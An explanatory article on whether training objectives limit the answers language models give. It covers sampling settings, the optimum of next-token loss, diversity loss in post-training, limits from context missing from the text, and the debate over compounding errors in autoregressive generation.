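# Does the training objective limit what kinds of answers language models can give?

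## What it means for an objective to limit answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running a very large body of text through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise or lower a chosen quantity called the training objective. The first objective usually rewards accurate prediction of existing text, and later ones reward answers that people or automatic checks score highly. People disagree about whether a model can give answers that none of its objectives favoured, or whether some answers stay rare, unreliable or out of reach however the user phrases the question, and part of the disagreement is about what "can" means.

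### From tokens to answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), "apple" is one token, while "unbelievable" splits into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of all tokens, called the vocabulary, before training begins. It typically contains around 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). In a standard toy example from the same notes, the model should predict "Berlin" after the words "The capital of Germany is".

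The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. A program that samples may therefore select a token other than the most likely one, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Formally, then, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* defines it, and any one answer is a single draw from that distribution.

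Suppose that a prompt has three acceptable answers, A, B and C, and that a base model (one with next-token training only) gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each answer be one token long. A program that samples straight from this distribution returns C about once in ten tries. Many products reshape the distribution first, by means of a temperature $t$. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses, one raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and divides by the total:

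$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/t}}$$

A temperature below 1 exaggerates the differences in probability between answers, and a temperature above 1 reduces them. Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and discards the rest. It is used because, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), sampling from the full distribution occasionally picks a very improbable token, and the text degenerates.

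| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 (always the likeliest token) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

C disappears under two of the five settings although the model is the same in every row. If a model never gives a certain answer, we therefore have to rule out the sampling settings before concluding that training is the cause. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) criticizes the popular phrase "average of the internet" on these grounds. Lin argues that bland output often comes from low temperature and uniform assistant prompts, and that the learned distribution includes rare patterns as well as common ones.

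### The usual order of training

Training begins with next-token prediction on a large corpus. At each position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to lower it. All training after this base stage is called post-training, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three phases of it that have become common. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on chosen example answers. The second, preference optimisation, moves the model towards answers that people or a judge model rate higher in comparisons. Its main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both normally include a KL penalty, which penalises moving the answer distribution away from that of the reference model, the model this phase started from.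 The last phase is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates answers, a program checks whether they are right, and the training program updates the weights accordingly.

Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the relative sizes of the training stages. The report *Olmo 3* (2025) divides base training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists 6 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining for the smaller, 7-billion-weight models. The reasoning variant, Think, was then trained on about 2.3 million example answers for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. This order is only a convention. Another Olmo 3 variant, RL-Zero, skips SFT and preference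 optimisation and goes directly from the base model to reinforcement learning.

All these objectives operate only during training. Afterward the weights stay fixed, and a deployed model computes no loss when it answers. The user cannot change the objective, and it can limit answers only through the weights that training produced. Those same weights can yield very different answers when the input changes. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected the language model Codex to genomics databases without a new objective and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

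Some argue that a text predictor can only give likely text. AIhub's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025) likens generation to plagiarism one word at a time. In *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, David Cropley of the University of South Australia derives a mathematical ceiling on creativity from the way models generate text, and places it at the boundary between everyday and professional work. Others argue that we can infer little about what a trained model can produce from its objective. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training with evolution, which shaped human brains for reproduction, yet people can do a sum without thinking about reproduction.

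The evolutionary comparison is more relevant to how a model arrives at an answer than to which answers it gives. A model might contain a detailed picture of the world and still return A six times in ten after training that rewards matching the frequencies of text. The word "likely" can also mislead, because a model can still give an unlikely answer. C is the least likely of the three, but a user who keeps asking will get it within an hour.

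### Possible, default, obtainable, reliable

An answer is possible if its probability is above zero. Softmax guarantees this for every string of tokens, so the objective excludes nothing by this test, although a sampling setting such as top-p can. Preference optimisation need not exclude anything either, even in theory. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty and a reference model that gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too. (The reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 Think uses no KL penalty, so the proof does not cover it.) But the test is very easy to pass. For example, "Time is a sandwich" is a possible reply to a request for a metaphor about time. A twenty-token answer passes even if each token has a probability of 0.01, which gives the whole answer a probability of $10^{-40}$, too low for it to appear in practice.

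A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt asks for no particular view or style. For metaphors about time, that answer is usually a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 replies used a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%; the shares overlap because 132 replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. An earlier paper, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), had described answers to a nearly identical prompt as two clusters, river and weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute that description because they find one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones. Much of the tail comes from five models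 that often offer several metaphors, so the rarer images may not appear in every model's answers.

Whether users can get a particular answer depends on whether they are willing to sample again or change the prompt. The probability that an answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in $k$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^k$. For C at 0.1, this is 65% in ten samples and 88% in twenty. At temperature 0.5, where C has fallen to 0.02, ten samples give only about 20%. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked directly to name a US state keep returning a few, such as California and Texas. When the prompt requests several answers with their probabilities, the spread comes close to the frequencies of state names in a large training corpus, so the models could already produce the rarer states. Still, such a prompt helps most when users suspect that something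 is missing, and people who ask once and take the first reply get the default answer.

Reliability is a stricter requirement than being able to produce a correct answer at least once. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3 models on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. Every model they tested, including the base model, solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in sixteen samples. On a single attempt, however, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think model 93%. Sampling sixteen times helps only if the user has a way to tell which answer to trust.

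These tests give different results in the small example. C is possible and obtainable, but it is not the default. Its reliability depends on what the user needs. The model succeeds on every draw if any of the three answers will do, but fails nine times in ten if the user's circumstances make only C useful. The claim that a text predictor gives only likely text is therefore most plausible about defaults and least plausible about what is possible, and most of the interesting disagreement is about the tests between those two.

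### Where a limit comes from

Suppose that after post-training the probability of C has dropped from 0.10 to 0.02. There are three places to look for the cause.

The first is the optimum of the objective, the distribution that a perfect learner would reach. For next-token training, the optimum reproduces the frequencies in the text, so a probability of 0.1 for C means that one in ten comparable texts continued with C. Reinforcement learning has a different optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings this optimum is itself narrow, whatever the algorithm. Each answer's probability at the optimum is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential function of its reward, so when the KL penalty is weak, a slightly higher reward gives A nearly all the probability. If a checker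 scores A, B and C as equally correct, their ratio stays at 6 to 3 to 1 however weak the penalty is, and C remains rare. This kind of limit comes from the objective rather than from imperfect learning, so the model shows it more exactly as training improves.

A limit can also come from the data. Zhang and colleagues propose that human raters favour familiar text even when it is no more correct, and they found this tendency in 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. If C is the unfamiliar answer, raters will score it lower, and the model will learn to avoid it even if the reward model and the optimisation are perfect. Raters with different tastes would have led to a different result under the same formula. Since the optimum depends on both the data and the formula, the practical way to separate their effects is to hold one constant and vary the other. Olmo 3 allows a rough version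 of this comparison, because its Think and Instruct variants go through the same three methods with different data. Karouzos and colleagues observe that the two variants lose most of their variety at different stages.

Finally, training may fail to reach the optimum. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama base model on 950 general examples and 35 metaphors, one of which answered the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" by comparing time to a sandwich. The training set had no other reply to that exact prompt, so a model that learned the set perfectly would answer "sandwich" every time. Over 100 samples, the fine-tuned model failed to learn the sandwich answer, and its most common answer, at 48%, was a river. It learned the sandwich answer only when the researchers put five to seven copies of the example into the set. They interpret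 this as a sign that SFT amplifies preferences from pretraining and rarely introduces new ones. The result also shows a model falling short of its objective, which is not entirely bad here, since a model that reached the optimum would be reciting its training set.

Developers need to know why a model rarely gives an answer because the remedies differ. More copies of an example, longer training or a larger model may bring a model closer to its optimum. None of these will make C common if the optimum itself gives C a probability of 0.02. The developers would then have to change the reward or find raters who like C better.

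## What next-token prediction rewards and what it leaves open

The loss in next-token training is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. This first training objective therefore does not by itself explain monotonous answers.

### The loss and its optimum

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, a model that gave C a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 when the text continues with C. At a probability of 0.01 it would be 4.61. (These figures use natural logarithms, and the unit is the nat.) Now take many texts with the same opening, whose continuations $x$ occur with frequencies $p(x)$, and a model that predicts them with probabilities $q(x)$. The average loss is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

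$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy of the data}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from data to model}}$$

The average loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. No model can reduce the entropy, because it depends only on the text, where the same opening can have several continuations. The KL divergence is zero when the probabilities match the frequencies exactly and positive otherwise, so the average loss is lowest only when they match.

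| Probabilities for A, B, C | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 (copies the data) | 0.898 | 0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.201 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.854 | 0.956 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite |

Of the three models with a finite loss, the one that nearly always answers A does worst, even worse than the one that ignores the data and gives all three answers equal probability. This ranking comes from the logarithm, and another scoring rule would reverse it. If training instead rewarded how often a token drawn from the model matches the actual one, it would favour the model that always answers A. That model would match 60% of the time, while one that copied the frequencies would match only 46% of the time.

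The protection is weaker for answers that are already rare. If an answer appears in one text in a thousand, a model that gives it a tenth of that probability, and spreads the remainder over the other answers in proportion, has an extra loss of only 0.0014 nats. The loss is still lowest when the model gives the rare answer at its true frequency, but a model can come very close to that minimum while giving it much less often.

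As Corielli (2026) points out in *The Need for an External Observer*, a corpus contains no probabilities, only sequences that people happened to write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible contexts of twenty tokens, so nearly every long context in the corpus occurs once, with one continuation. A model optimized perfectly for the training text alone would give that continuation a probability of 1 and so recite the corpus. To predict new text from the same sources well, a model has to treat similar contexts alike. That may be harder where many continuations are acceptable. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) models a context as having $k$ equally valid next tokens and argues that prediction becomes intrinsically harder as $k$ grows. This is a limit on learning, since the optimum in that model still gives each valid token a probability of $1/k$.

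Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to a much smaller and more uniform set of texts, so a model that copies those texts faithfully may give a narrower range of answers.

### What the next-token form excludes

Writing one token at a time looks like a restriction, because people often decide on an ending before they write the beginning. As far as the distribution over finished texts is concerned, it excludes nothing. The chain rule of probability holds for every distribution over sequences:

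$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A next-token predictor can reproduce text that was composed in a different order. For example, a poet might write two-word poems by always choosing the last word first. She picks "night" or "day" with equal probability. Before "night" she writes "dark" 90% of the time and "bright" otherwise, and before "day" she writes "bright" 80% of the time and "dark" otherwise. Her poems are then "dark night" (45%), "bright day" (40%), "dark day" (10%) and "bright night" (5%). A predictor working from left to right can match these frequencies by starting with "dark" with probability 0.55 and "bright" otherwise, then following "dark" with "night" with probability about 0.82 and "bright" with "day" with probability about 0.89. A reader could not tell from any number of poems which of the two chose the last word first.

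To give "dark" the right probability, the predictor has to consider every ending she might have had in mind, weighted by how often she chooses it. This is easy with two endings but hard with the possible endings of a proof or a detective novel. A model that gets the early tokens slightly wrong may compound its errors or fail to plan, and in either case it has failed to compute the optimum. By contrast, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) starts from the observation that models trained to predict the next word appear to produce coherent documents.

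The size and design of a real model also restrict which distributions it can represent, whatever its training objective. A model turns the context into a list of $d$ numbers and compares it with a list of the same length for each token. *All or None* (2024) cites a proof that models of this form can approximate any conditional distribution to arbitrary precision if $d$ is large enough. The proof covers real-valued inputs, and the paper says only that similar results may apply to next-token predictors. Any particular model has a fixed $d$ and a fixed number of weights, so it cannot represent some distributions exactly.

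Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so no token's probability is ever zero. A token that scores 20 points below the top token still has about two billionths of the top token's probability. If a continuation never occurs in the training data, the loss is lowest when its probability is exactly zero, which training can approach but never reach.

### One model, many kinds of writer

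The frequencies that a model copies depend on all the preceding text, so a different prompt leads to different frequencies. Suppose that specialists wrote a tenth of the texts in the running example, and that they answer A, B and C with frequencies of 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, while everyone else answers with frequencies of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05. Together these give the example's overall frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a user phrases the question in technical terms that specialists use nine times as often as other people do, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the text comes from a specialist rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The best prediction becomes 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so C is three times as likely as before, although the model's weights and training objective haven't changed.

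In general, with $w$ for the kind of writer and $c$ for the context, the optimum is a mixture:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,p(x\mid w,c)$$

The pseudonymous writer janus popularized this picture in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which calls the trained model a simulator and the characters whose text it continues simulacra. On this view, a base model has no single voice or opinion of its own. The prompt makes some writers more probable than others, and so does each sentence the model adds. An answer that begins like a specialist's raises the probability that a specialist is writing, so the rest tends to read like a specialist's too. This mixture of writers differs from an average because a sampled answer can come wholly from one sort of writer instead of blending them all.

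*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) describes an idealised corpus, due to Xie and colleagues, in which each document has a hidden concept, such as nationality, that governs its text. A prompt might then contain the examples "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American". Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a model that matches such a corpus completes the next example according to the concept once the prompt contains enough examples. The model needs no training on that specific task, because inferring the concept is part of predicting the text.

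Different mixtures of writers can produce the same distribution of texts. If each writer varied between A, B and C in the ratio 6:3:1, the answers to the original prompt would have the same frequencies, but technical wording would not make C more likely. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that with an expressive pretrained model, many such splits preserve the same distribution over texts, and that the central question is how to choose a useful one. The writers in the formula are therefore a way of describing the distribution, and showing that they correspond to separate parts of a network would take further evidence.

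A prompt also leads a base model to imitate certain writers only to the extent that its words are associated with them. Text that follows "a brilliant mathematician gave this proof" may come from a mathematician, but it may also come from a novelist who could not have written the proof, and a perfect predictor would account for both possibilities. Users who want excellent answers from a base model therefore need a prompt that excellent writers produce more often than other people do, and a prompt that praises the writer may not meet that condition.

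### Predicting an author and imitating one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the objective rewards more ability than people have, even if the optimum copies what people write. A predictor has to give a high probability to the particular text an author wrote, which can be much harder than an imitator's task of producing text that the author could have written.

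One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list, or wanted to imitate it, could choose two primes such as 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A predictor is given 8633 first and has to find 89. If it cannot factor and spreads its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, its loss on that entry is 3.04 nats, compared with nearly zero for a predictor that can factor. If the primes had several hundred digits, no known method on ordinary computers could factor their product in a reasonable time, although multiplying them would still take only a moment.

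Ordinary text has the same structure in milder forms. A report of an experiment describes the method before the result. The author learned the result by doing the experiment, but a predictor can anticipate it only by understanding the subject. The loss therefore keeps rewarding ability even after the model could pass for the author. It doesn't reward trying to predict what is random, such as a die roll in a published table, which adds to the entropy however good the predictor is.

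The argument is sound about which abilities the objective rewards, but it does not show that training will produce them, or that a model with them will answer correctly. Suppose that 70% of the texts that raise a certain question answer it correctly and 30% repeat a popular mistake. A model that can work out the correct answer still has the lowest loss if it gives the mistake a probability of 0.3, because it is trained to predict what people wrote, and some of them were wrong. Greater ability can also make the model better at recognising the sort of author who makes the mistake. A prompt may lead the model to answer as a careful author would, and post-training may make such answers the default, but next-token training alone gives the correct answer no advantage beyond its frequency.

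### Prompts outside the data

The optimum of the training objective determines the model's answers only for contexts that occur in the data. Reizinger and colleagues argue that models with identical loss on new text can behave quite differently elsewhere, and they built a small example to check this.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string follows two rules. It has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model prompts that already break the rule about order, such as "abaa". No string that follows both rules begins that way, so the data do not determine how to continue. A model may still follow the rule about numbers, for instance by adding "bb" to make three of each, or it may do something else. Neither choice affects the loss, because the loss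 is an average over contexts weighted by their frequency, and this one never occurs.

With prompts of eight letters, the trained model made the numbers match in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, up from zero before training. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two comparison models with an additional loss term, using helpful examples for one and misleading examples for the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on test strings but differed widely in how often they kept the numbers equal on the broken prompts. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well.

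Unlike in this language, hardly any string of words is strictly impossible in human writing. Reizinger and colleagues accept that a distribution that gives every sequence some probability has a unique optimum, but they reply that a model can be extremely close to the optimum and still differ from it where it matters. Suppose that one training text in a trillion opens with a certain prompt, and that a model gives the answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 instead of the correct 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its loss on the prompt rises by 3.25 nats, but its average loss rises by only about three trillionths of a nat, which no developer would notice. A user who types the prompt will see C almost every time. For the idealised corpus of hidden concepts, the paper proves that however small the permitted difference in loss, some distribution within it fails to infer the right answer from sufficiently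 long lists of examples.

The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that ordinary training finds them, and real models often learn from examples in the prompt, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment with letters is more informative about what training finds, because the unassisted model kept the rule only some of the time.

Two models can even give identical answers to everything and still respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small transformer in a larger one so that the larger one computed the same function. Training did not favour the embedded version, although the next-token loss was the same, and accuracy after fine-tuning differed by 10%. This matters for nearly every model in public use, because developers put base models through several more stages of training.

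These points weaken attempts to infer a model's limits from its training objective. For unusual prompts, including many requests that people call creative, the objective doesn't rule out a good answer or guarantee one. The model's response depends on its network, the training method and the patterns it has learned from more common text.

### Text without its circumstances

The loss also doesn't measure anything the text leaves out. People write about things they have seen, want or know, but they never write most of this down. Corielli gives a small mathematical model of the consequences. A source produces a sequence of zeros and ones and is always in one of two hidden states. In the regular state each digit is the opposite of the one before, and in the random state a fair coin toss determines each digit. The source usually stays in its current state but occasionally switches.

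An ideal predictor sees only the digits. Let $\pi$ be the probability, given those digits, that the source is now in the regular state. The predictor then gives the next alternating digit a probability of

$$\alpha=\pi+\tfrac12(1-\pi)=\tfrac12(1+\pi)$$

After a long run of alternating digits, $\pi$ might be 0.9 and $\alpha$ would be 0.95. If the source is actually in the random state, the true probability is 0.5, and the predictor is far too confident. Its prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, while the true distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap and the misplaced confidence "false authority". More data, a larger network or better optimisation cannot remove the gap, because the predictor already makes the best possible prediction from the digits alone.

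Changing the sampling settings does not help either. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the predictor's 0.95 to 0.81, which is closer to the truth if the source is in the random state but raises the chance of a wrong digit from 5% to 19% if it is in the regular state. Outside information does help. Suppose an instrument reports the current state correctly with probability $\gamma$, and it now reports "random". Corielli shows that this report outweighs the misleading digits exactly when $\gamma$ is greater than $\pi$. With $\pi$ at 0.9, an instrument that is right 80% of the time lowers the predictor's 0.95 only to 0.85, one that is right 95% of the time lowers it to 0.66, and only a perfect one lowers it to 0.5. The instrument represents a retrieved document, a software tool or a human reviewer, and the result holds only if the model has learned to use such evidence.

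Corielli's theorem is mathematically correct, but it covers only the cases in which the source is in the random state, where the predictor is overconfident. Of all the cases with the same digits, 90% are in the regular state, where the digits always alternate, and 10% are in the random state, where the next digit alternates half the time. The next digit therefore alternates in 95% of cases, which is the probability the predictor gives, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the regular cases it is too cautious, because it gives a probability of 5% to a digit that cannot occur. An observer who could see the hidden state would have an average uncertainty of only 0.1 bits, which is less than the predictor has from the text alone.

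The stronger claim, that text cannot reveal the circumstances behind it, does not follow from the model. A source that stayed in the random state would usually be identifiable within a few digits, since the chance that ten tosses in a row continue the alternation is one in 1,024. The predictor remains uncertain because the source can switch without notice. Corielli accepts that there is no gap where the text already contains everything relevant to the continuation. A two-state model does not show how often that is true of real questions. It is probably true when someone asks for the capital of Germany, but probably not when a patient asks whether to worry about a headache and leaves out a recent fall. A model answering that patient may produce a confident guess because most people who wrote about similar headaches had good reason to be confident.

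Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, reach a similar result by a different route and test it on real language. They ask how often a listener can recover the meaning $M$ that a speaker intended from the utterance $U$ alone, without the context $C$. The listener's uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

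The term $H(M\mid U,C)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who was present, and it is normally small. The term $I(M;C\mid U)$ is what the context adds to the words. From the total, a standard result called Fano's inequality gives a ceiling on the probability $P$ of recovering the right meaning among $|\mathcal M|$ possible ones:

$$P\le 1-\frac{H(M\mid U)-H_2(P)}{\log(|\mathcal M|-1)}$$

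Here $H_2(P)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $P$, and the ceiling is the largest $P$ that satisfies the inequality. The ceiling would be one in twelve if an utterance left twelve meanings equally likely, and 1 if it left no doubt about the meaning.

Cheng and Cotterell ran their first test in Mandarin, where speakers may drop a pronoun if the listener can supply it. "Have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" They took 904,996 short utterances from Chinese television subtitles, 20.3% of which had no pronoun. They then trained a small network to infer the intended pronoun from the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion weights. They calculated a ceiling of 0.93 or 0.94 (the paper gives both figures). A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time, and none of the six models did considerably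 better. In a second test, speakers had described one of three colour chips to a partner, with messages such as "Darkish red". The best guesses at the exact colour again stayed below the ceiling, which was 0.70 for the margin of error that the paper highlights.

The models' scores stayed below the ceiling, but this only weakly confirms it, since a score above it would have meant a mistake in the proof or in the estimates. The models' small gain over the simple rule is more informative. If that rule is right whenever the pronoun is present, it is right in about 26% of the remaining utterances, while the ceiling would allow 65% to 70%. Either the ceiling is loose or the activations hold less information than the words could provide. Cheng and Cotterell note that larger models, which they could not test, might come closer to the ceiling.

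The paper counts earlier conversation as context, so "text alone" means a single utterance. In normal use, a language model reads everything that came before, and someone who reads a whole scene in subtitles can often tell who is asking whom for chewing gum. Three of the six models had also learned from images, and some had gone through instruction tuning, but they had no great advantage because they too received only the one sentence. The limit therefore comes from missing input, which a user can often supply.

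### "Only a next-token predictor"

These results provide the best available version of an old objection. The casual version is that a model has learned only which words tend to follow which, so it can only give plausible text. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) ask, "Can a mere next-token predictor faithfully model human intelligence?" They consider this a real concern surrounded by misconceptions, and much of their argument is about training and planning.

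The most influential version is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 thought experiment, which Cheng and Cotterell summarise. An octopus taps an undersea cable and listens to two people exchanging messages, but never sees the world they are talking about. Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn what the messages mean, because meaning connects words with the speakers' intentions and with things outside language. A model trained only on text is in the same position. It may become very good at continuing the conversation, but its replies would still be only what such people tend to write.

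Philosophers of language have long distinguished what a word means by convention from what a speaker intends by it. In an example from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" to a coworker. By convention the word means a slab, but the builder intends "Bring me the stone slab." Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling applies to intended meaning. It may not apply to reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model's words can refer to things because of the history that connects those words, through human speakers, to the world. On that view, a speaker can refer to Berlin without having seen it. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in June 2026 from an internalist position, which places meaning in the speaker's mind. Whether training on text implies that a model's words mean nothing therefore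 depends on a theory of meaning, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

The journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in an article that developers also use fine-tuning and RLHF, and readers objected that these are extra layers on a machine that basically predicts tokens. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that this objection confuses the process that shaped a system with the way the system works. Besides comparing training to evolution, he compares it to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly because it helps predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult who later does a sum is simply adding.

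Alexander's example from inside a model is an Anthropic study of how its model Claude predicts the next line break in a page of text, which is literally next-token prediction. By his account, the network represents quantities such as the number of characters in the current line as positions along a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. The study refutes the claim that next-token training can produce only statistics about which tokens usually follow which. It covers one task in one model, so it does not show that every answer has an equally good mechanism behind it.

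The loss formula supports Alexander here. It includes the model's output probabilities but not how the model arrives at them, so training favours whatever computation predicts well. A table of past continuations would need a row for each of the $10^{100}$ twenty-token contexts mentioned earlier, and it could not make a prediction for a context it did not contain. To predict new text well, a network of any feasible size therefore has to compute its predictions instead of looking them up.

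Still, the mechanism that scores best under next-token training reproduces a popular mistake as often as the texts contain it. Alexander allows that people and models will differ, perhaps in important ways, because of what each has learned to predict. He defers the critics' arguments about false statements and about the difference between tokens and sense data. The results on missing circumstances are relevant to those arguments.

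The critics are therefore right about what base training targets, and right that text sometimes omits the information needed to decide between two answers. But they are wrong to treat plausible answers as a restricted class. On well-documented subjects, the true answer is usually also the most plausible one. A prompt can make an uncommon answer plausible by changing who seems to be writing, and even when an answer remains uncommon, the base model gives it roughly as often as people do. If a tenth of the relevant texts contain C but a finished assistant never gives it, optimal next-token prediction cannot be the reason.

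## Answers that next-token training learns badly

A perfect next-token predictor would give each answer as often as people write it, but real models don't. On some tasks they make small errors that add up over a long answer, and on others training never teaches them to make even the first choice correctly.

### Errors that add up

In September 2025 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the tokens before it. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun's slides gave each token a probability $\varepsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

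$$P(\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

LeCun added that this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, or every few sentences. The arithmetic is right, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it rests on the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be repaired.

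The assumption that errors are independent greatly affects the result. Suppose a model gets 10% of the tokens wrong in one answer out of ten, because it doesn't know the subject, and makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its average error rate is 1% per token. The formula predicts that 13% of its 200-token answers will be correct, but 90% are. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the assumption is a poor fit for transformers in particular, since they take in their own earlier output at every step.

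The formula also depends on a clear definition of an error. In the version that Bachmann and Nagarajan analyse, only one response is correct, so any departure from it is an error. But most questions have many good answers, and a token that differs from the expected one may begin another good answer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant similarly argued that text can drift away from the training distribution without becoming incoherent or false.

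Self-correction changes the long-run result. Suppose that a correct piece of working goes wrong at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, and that one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $c$. A proof in *Faith and Fate* (2023) implies that after many steps the probability of being on track is at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}$$

If the two rates stay constant, the probability settles at exactly this value. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $c$ at 5%, it is 83%, however long the answer gets. It falls to zero only if $c$ is zero. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) in effect assumes this by stipulating that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if the model has to reproduce a text exactly, but not if it can correct a mistake in a calculation by redoing the line.

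Better models may not recover more easily, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and fixing an error as separate abilities, and proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. If a better model cut $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% but its recovery rate also fell, to 0.5%, the ceiling would still be 83%. An outside checker is more dependable where one exists. If each of ten steps is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 35% of the time, but if a checker rejects every wrong step and allows up to three attempts at each, that rises to 99%. Miranda suggests testing this with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but gives no results.

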